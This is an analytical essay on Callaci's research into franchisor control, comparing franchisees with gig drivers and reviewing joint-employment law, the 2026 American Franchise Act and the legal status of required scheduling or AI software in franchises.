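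Very few of these differences could be told apart from zero once the team also compared chains within the same industry. Restraints may still affect pay. Most contracts include data access, so many industries have only a few chains without it for comparison. But the first result may simply reflect that restaurants pay badly and use many restraints.

The data have other limits. Most advertisements didn't state a salary, and the team couldn't tell whether a franchisee or the company had posted each job. They also tested each restraint separately, so an effect of mandatory hours could show up as an effect of data access. Callaci and colleagues say their results are not causal. To find out whether monitoring lowers pay, they would need cases where a restraint changed over time, or applied to some workers and not others, for reasons unrelated to wages.

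## Who should be responsible, and does the argument extend to gig work and AI?

In *Puppet Entrepreneurship*, Callaci suggests that lawmakers could ask whether any nominally independent business has the power to make decisions or carries out prescribed tasks. He thinks the answer could help with both misclassification and joint employment. In a franchised restaurant, a misclassification dispute would be about whether the owner is really the franchisor's employee, while a joint-employment dispute would be about whether the cook has two employers.

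Landlords, lenders and suppliers limit what almost any business can do, so a court would need a more precise standard for which decisions matter and how many of them an owner must control.

### Two franchisees and a driver

A franchisee who chooses the suppliers and sets the prices is an independent business by Callaci's test, and there is little reason to hold the franchisor responsible for the wages the franchisee pays.

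A franchisee who controls neither prices nor suppliers is harder to classify. Most of the work follows the manual, but the franchisee still hires the staff, sets their wages and draws up the schedule. These decisions matter more to workers than the choice of supplier. In his interview with Pitchfork Economics, Callaci described such franchisees as "basically labor supervisors" and compared them to middle managers. A manager at a company-owned restaurant also schedules staff, and the company is still the employer. Unlike a franchisee, though, the manager doesn't keep the profits and can't sell the restaurant.

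A franchisee's freedom can also shrink after signing. The Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on franchising in 2023. *Risks to Small Business Success in Franchising*, a 2024 FTC staff paper, reports that franchisees' top concern was franchisors changing the operating manual unilaterally. One franchisee had agreed to stay open until 9 p.m., and the franchisor then used the manual to extend this to 9:30 for online orders. Defenders of such changes said chains must keep up with customers and competitors. About 40 percent of the franchisees who commented supported the status quo, so many don't seem to feel like puppets. But the commenters chose to respond, so they may not be typical.

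A ride-hail driver has less say over the service than either franchisee. The company sets the fare, matches the driver with a passenger and records the trip. But the driver decides when to work, can turn down trips and can use a rival's app on the same day. Callaci's question has a mixed answer here because the company prescribes most of the task but not the hours.

### How far the gig comparison goes

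Callaci later made the comparison himself. In the Slate article *Uber Drivers and McDonald's Franchise Owners Have a Common Enemy*, he and Vaheesan, a colleague at the Open Markets Institute, argue that both groups bear the risks of owning a business and the burdens of having a job. They say headquarters dictates prices, routes and operating hours. The claim about hours fits McDonald's but not Uber, whose drivers choose when to log in.

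Franchising most resembles gig work in its monitoring and set terms. Franchisees and drivers both sign standard contracts they have little chance of negotiating. The company can then monitor their work from a distance and end the relationship if it is dissatisfied. Callaci's model of effort could apply to both, since a driver who fears losing access to the app has a reason to work harder.

The comparison between franchisees and gig drivers is weaker on capital and employees. A McDonald's franchisee invests more than $1 million and hires a whole staff, while a driver typically brings a car and employs nobody. The franchisee therefore has much more to lose by leaving, and a non-compete clause may rule out joining a rival chain. The driver is freer to leave, even though the franchisee looks more like a business owner.

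The legal problem also differs. As Vaheesan and Callaci explain, Uber controls its workers directly but calls them independent contractors, whereas McDonald's places a middleman between itself and the workers. The main legal question is therefore whether Uber misclassifies its drivers, and whether McDonald's is a joint employer of the restaurant workers. Amazon's outsourced delivery program, which Callaci mentioned in the podcast interview, is closer to franchising than Uber is, because outside firms employ the drivers.

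Federal wage law already applies a test to drivers that resembles Callaci's question. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a final rule announced on November 19, classifies workers by whether they are in business for themselves or depend economically on a company for work. According to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), the two "core" factors with the most weight are the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. Drivers who can't change the fare have few ways to earn more besides driving longer or choosing better hours and trips. The company can answer that being able to choose their hours makes them independent. State laws can still set stricter tests.

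### What joint-employment law asks instead

Callaci examines how much the franchisee decides, but under joint-employment law a franchisor's responsibility depends on what it does to the workers. Southland, the 7-Eleven franchisor, won its case in 1968 because the franchisee ran the store's labor relations, whatever else the contract prescribed.

The National Labor Relations Board came closer to Callaci's view in *Browning-Ferris* (2015), a case about a waste company that got recycling workers from a staffing firm. The Board counted both indirect control, which a company exercises through an intermediary, and reserved control, which a contract allows but the company may never use. Under that approach, telling a franchisee to cut the night crew could count as control over the crew, but a rule about ketchup suppliers still wouldn't, even if many such rules together left the franchisee with little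 to manage except the staff.

Most courts have looked for direct supervision, as the legal scholars Elmore and Griffith show in *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* (2021). Workers at the Jimmy John's sandwich chain had evidence that the chain's representatives directed franchisees' staffing levels and schedules, but the court was not persuaded because the representatives took no part in interviewing or choosing staff.

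In a case against Domino's Pizza, however, the court let workers add the company as a defendant. They argued that Domino's had indirect control, partly because it had access to the franchisee's pay records, which showed violations. The ruling makes electronic access legally relevant, though letting a claim proceed is much less than finding joint employment. Elmore and Griffith describe such rulings as the minority approach.

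The Domino's argument may also discourage franchisors from looking at pay records, because seeing them would help to make the franchisor liable. Yet franchisors are well placed to notice when a franchisee is underpaying people.

### The rules in December 2026

According to JD Supra's *NLRB Goes Back to the Employer-Friendly Future*, federal labor law currently uses a narrow test, under which a company is a joint employer only if it directly decides something basic about the job, such as pay. A power that the company never uses, or uses only in isolated instances, is not enough. The National Labor Relations Board first adopted this rule in 2020. It tried to return to the broader *Browning-Ferris* approach in 2023, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the new rule before it took effect (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Board therefore changed little in practice when it formally restored the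 2020 rule in February 2026.

That same week, the Board applied the 2015 test to Browning-Ferris itself, because an appeals court had told it to. The Board found that the company jointly employed the recycling workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Browning-Ferris Saga Returns With Joint Employer Ruling* (2026). The union had filed its petition in 2013.

For minimum wage and overtime, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) proposed a separate rule in April. It would ask whether a company:

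- hires or fires the worker;
- substantially supervises and controls the worker's schedule or conditions;
- determines the worker's pay;
- maintains the worker's employment records.

Under the proposal, operating as a franchisor and setting quality-control standards would both be irrelevant. The question about records could matter for franchisors that run their franchisees' payroll systems, although being able to see a record is not the same as maintaining it. In June, four senators asked the department to withdraw the proposal, according to Senator Edward Markey's office (2026). The department does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

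Congress may settle the matter for franchising by statute. The House passed the American Franchise Act on December 2, 2026, by 231 votes to 187, with 20 Democrats in favor (Henderson, *American Franchise Act Passes House*, 2026). The bill would write the narrow test into both labor law and wage law, so a future Board could not widen it for franchisors. The table gives examples from the bill as introduced (U.S. Congress, *American Franchise Act*, 2025).

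| Term of employment | Counts as the franchisor's direct control | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Setting employees' work schedules | Setting opening hours or minimum staffing levels |
| Hiring | Choosing who gets the job | Setting minimum hiring standards or recommending staffing changes |
| Discipline | Deciding to suspend an employee | Telling the franchisee about poor performance |
| Supervision | Consistently instructing employees how to work, or issuing their appraisals | Setting brand standards for the work |
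| Direction | Assigning particular employees their schedules, positions and tasks | Offering tools for the franchisee to consider using |

Most of the pressure Callaci describes falls in the right-hand column. McDonald's could see from its data that a restaurant is slow, remind the franchisee of the 60-second target and recommend a different number of staff, all without becoming a joint employer. Calemine (2025), writing to senators for the AFL-CIO union federation, objects that workers would have to bargain with a franchisee who can't change the franchisor's staffing rules. If those rules led to unpaid overtime, the franchisee alone would owe the money.

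Henderson reports that Senate leaders had not committed to a vote on the bill. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in January, the bill lapses, and its supporters would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

### Are brand standards employment control?

Franchisors object that trademark law requires them to do much of what Callaci criticizes. Michael Seid, who runs the consultancy MSA Worldwide, traces this duty to the Lanham Act of 1946 in *The Ghost of David Weil and the Machinery of Anti-Franchise Advocacy*. He adds that standards for food and premises leave employment decisions to the franchisee. The House bill's findings state the same position.

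Elmore and Griffith dispute that franchisees are as free as this suggests. They studied 44 fast-food contracts from 2016 and documents from legal proceedings against McDonald's and Domino's. Franchisors often phrased their advice on pay and working conditions as recommendations, but franchisees treated it as binding because the franchisor had so much power over their future. Elmore and Griffith want courts to consider the combined effect of everything a franchisor does or could do to influence working conditions at its franchisees' outlets, including manuals, training, monitoring and evaluations. They believe courts could do this without greatly expanding existing law.

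This is a good reply to the claim that franchisees decide freely about staff, at least at the large fast-food chains. The trademark argument needs a different answer. A duty to control quality doesn't explain why a franchisor would need to choose the payroll software, and it doesn't settle who should pay when the franchisor's control leads to unpaid wages.

Seid's objection is stronger against a broad version of Callaci's proposal. Nearly every chain restricts what its franchisees sell, so a test that treated such restrictions as proof of dependence would make almost every franchisor responsible for its franchisees' workers. Seid expects that chains would respond by taking over the outlets themselves. Workers might gain from having a richer employer, but people who hoped to own an outlet would lose the chance.

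### Required software and AI

*Puppet Entrepreneurship* is about access to computers and data under contracts from 2017, and its findings don't cover AI. Applying them to *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to discipline workers, is a reasonable inference because franchising and algorithmic management raise the same questions about who chose the system, who sees the data, and whether the system scores or directs the staff.

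An older case shows how courts may treat such software. According to Elmore and Griffith, McDonald's required a California franchisee to use a payroll system that recorded overtime only after fifty hours a week, so workers didn't get all the pay state law entitled them to. The workers sued McDonald's as a joint employer. In *Salazar v. McDonald's* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. In the court's view, McDonald's had given the franchisee at most "bad tools or bad advice." McDonald's had chosen the system but didn't directly hire, fire or supervise the workers.

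A chain might offer its franchisees an AI system that predicts how busy each shift will be and writes the schedule. If franchisees can ignore it, they still set the schedule, and the House bill as introduced would treat the system as a tool they may consider using. If the contract requires them to follow it, the franchisor has taken over one of the few decisions that Callaci thinks franchisees have left. A worker could then argue that the franchisor is assigning individual schedules, which would count as direct control even under the bill.

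The hard case is a system that is optional on paper. A franchisor that can see which franchisees override the schedule could raise the overrides at contract renewal. Elmore and Griffith's evidence on recommendations suggests that many franchisees would then follow the software. The bill would probably still protect the franchisor, but the answer to Callaci's question would count against it.

Franchisors could face more legal risk if their systems rated each worker's speed or politeness, because the ratings might count as performance appraisals, which the bill lists as a form of direct supervision. In Callaci's account, the franchisor relies on the franchisee to watch the workers. Software that rates or instructs workers individually would reduce that reliance, and the franchise would start to resemble Uber. The bill doesn't mention AI, so courts would have to decide whether a rating produced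 by software is an appraisal by the franchisor.

### Influence and *Chains of Command*

Callaci's research has reached federal officials, but mainly through work other than *Puppet Entrepreneurship*. In the 2024 paper, the FTC staff cite his companion article, *What Do Franchisees Do?*, on mandatory opening hours, price ranges, non-compete clauses and franchisors' rights to step in when a franchisee sells. They also cite his historical article on the growth of franchising in the 1950s. They quote Elmore for the argument that franchisors' deep involvement in stores can encourage labor violations.

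*Chains of Command*, Callaci's 2026 book, is mostly about how franchisors won the legal right to control their franchisees. It has a chapter on the mechanisms of that control, according to the bookseller Akademika's contents list. But Callaci told Pitchfork Economics that franchisors vary in how they run the model, which he described as a finding from his statistical research and "a little bit outside the book." He added that many franchisors, though not all, exercise "minute, even up-to-the-minute control." The contract data from his earlier work therefore still seem to be his main evidence on monitoring.

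The American Prospect's (2026) review of the book describes Bob Baber, a Quiznos franchisee who spent $100,000 and 18 months fighting over a venue and arbitration clause before a court heard the merits of his case. His experience shows how a contract can make leaving or suing expensive, but not how often this happens.

Seid's attack on the book is weaker as a review because he admits he hadn't read it, but he raises a serious problem for Callaci's wider argument. Fast-food workers change jobs constantly, and a no-poaching clause that keeps them out of other outlets of the same chain doesn't stop them from joining a competitor across the parking lot. If similar jobs are that easy to find, workers can't be very afraid of dismissal, and closer monitoring, which relies on that fear, is less effective. Callaci could reply that the competitor is probably a franchise with much the same contract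 and pay. That would explain why these workers seldom get ahead by changing jobs, but not why they would fear being fired.
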